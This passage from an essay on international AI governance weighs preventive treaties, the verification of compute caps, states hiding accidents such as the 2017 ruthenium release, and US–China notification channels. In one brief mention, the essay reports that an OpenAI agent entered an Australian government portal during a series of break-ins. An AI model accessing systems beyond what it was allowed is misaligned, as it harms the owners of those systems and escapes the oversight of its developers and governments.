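Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that states will ever have the incentives to make preventive agreements. He points to the naval arms race after the First World War, which stopped with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. These changes had lowered *g* in the formula. Leading AI companies and their governments still expect large gains from being first, so his argument is strong against a treaty that limits development, but weaker against notification and hotlines, which don't require anyone to give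 up an advantage.

### Could anyone check?

In March 2026, Chatham House judged that China could not accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, which an enforceable treaty might require. It also saw no incentive for the United States to restrict its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. The summer's break-ins and the two summits came later, but neither summit produced a public agreement on inspections.

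Inspectors could check some things without seeing a model's weights. A cap on the size of training runs is easier to verify than a ban on a dangerous ability, because huge data centres are hard to hide. But inspectors would probably miss later improvements to a finished model. Outsiders can also test models that are already public, as Chatham House suggests, though these tests don't cover the unreleased models that governments worry about most.

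States can also hide accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No country reported an accident to the IAEA, despite the Early Notification Convention, which now has 136 parties according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility. Other countries learned of the release only because radiation crosses borders and instruments can measure it.

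An AI incident may leave no trace abroad. If it does, as when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal, the victim may not recognise the cause. The developer's own government may not know either, because it depends on companies to tell it. If states are required to notify each other, companies therefore need to be required to report to their own governments, with a shorter deadline.

Governments also have reason to keep some warnings secret. The American officials who feared that China might steal research on encryption would have been unlikely to describe the problem over a shared channel. A US–China channel will probably work better for accidents that both sides can already see than for discoveries that would give one side an advantage.
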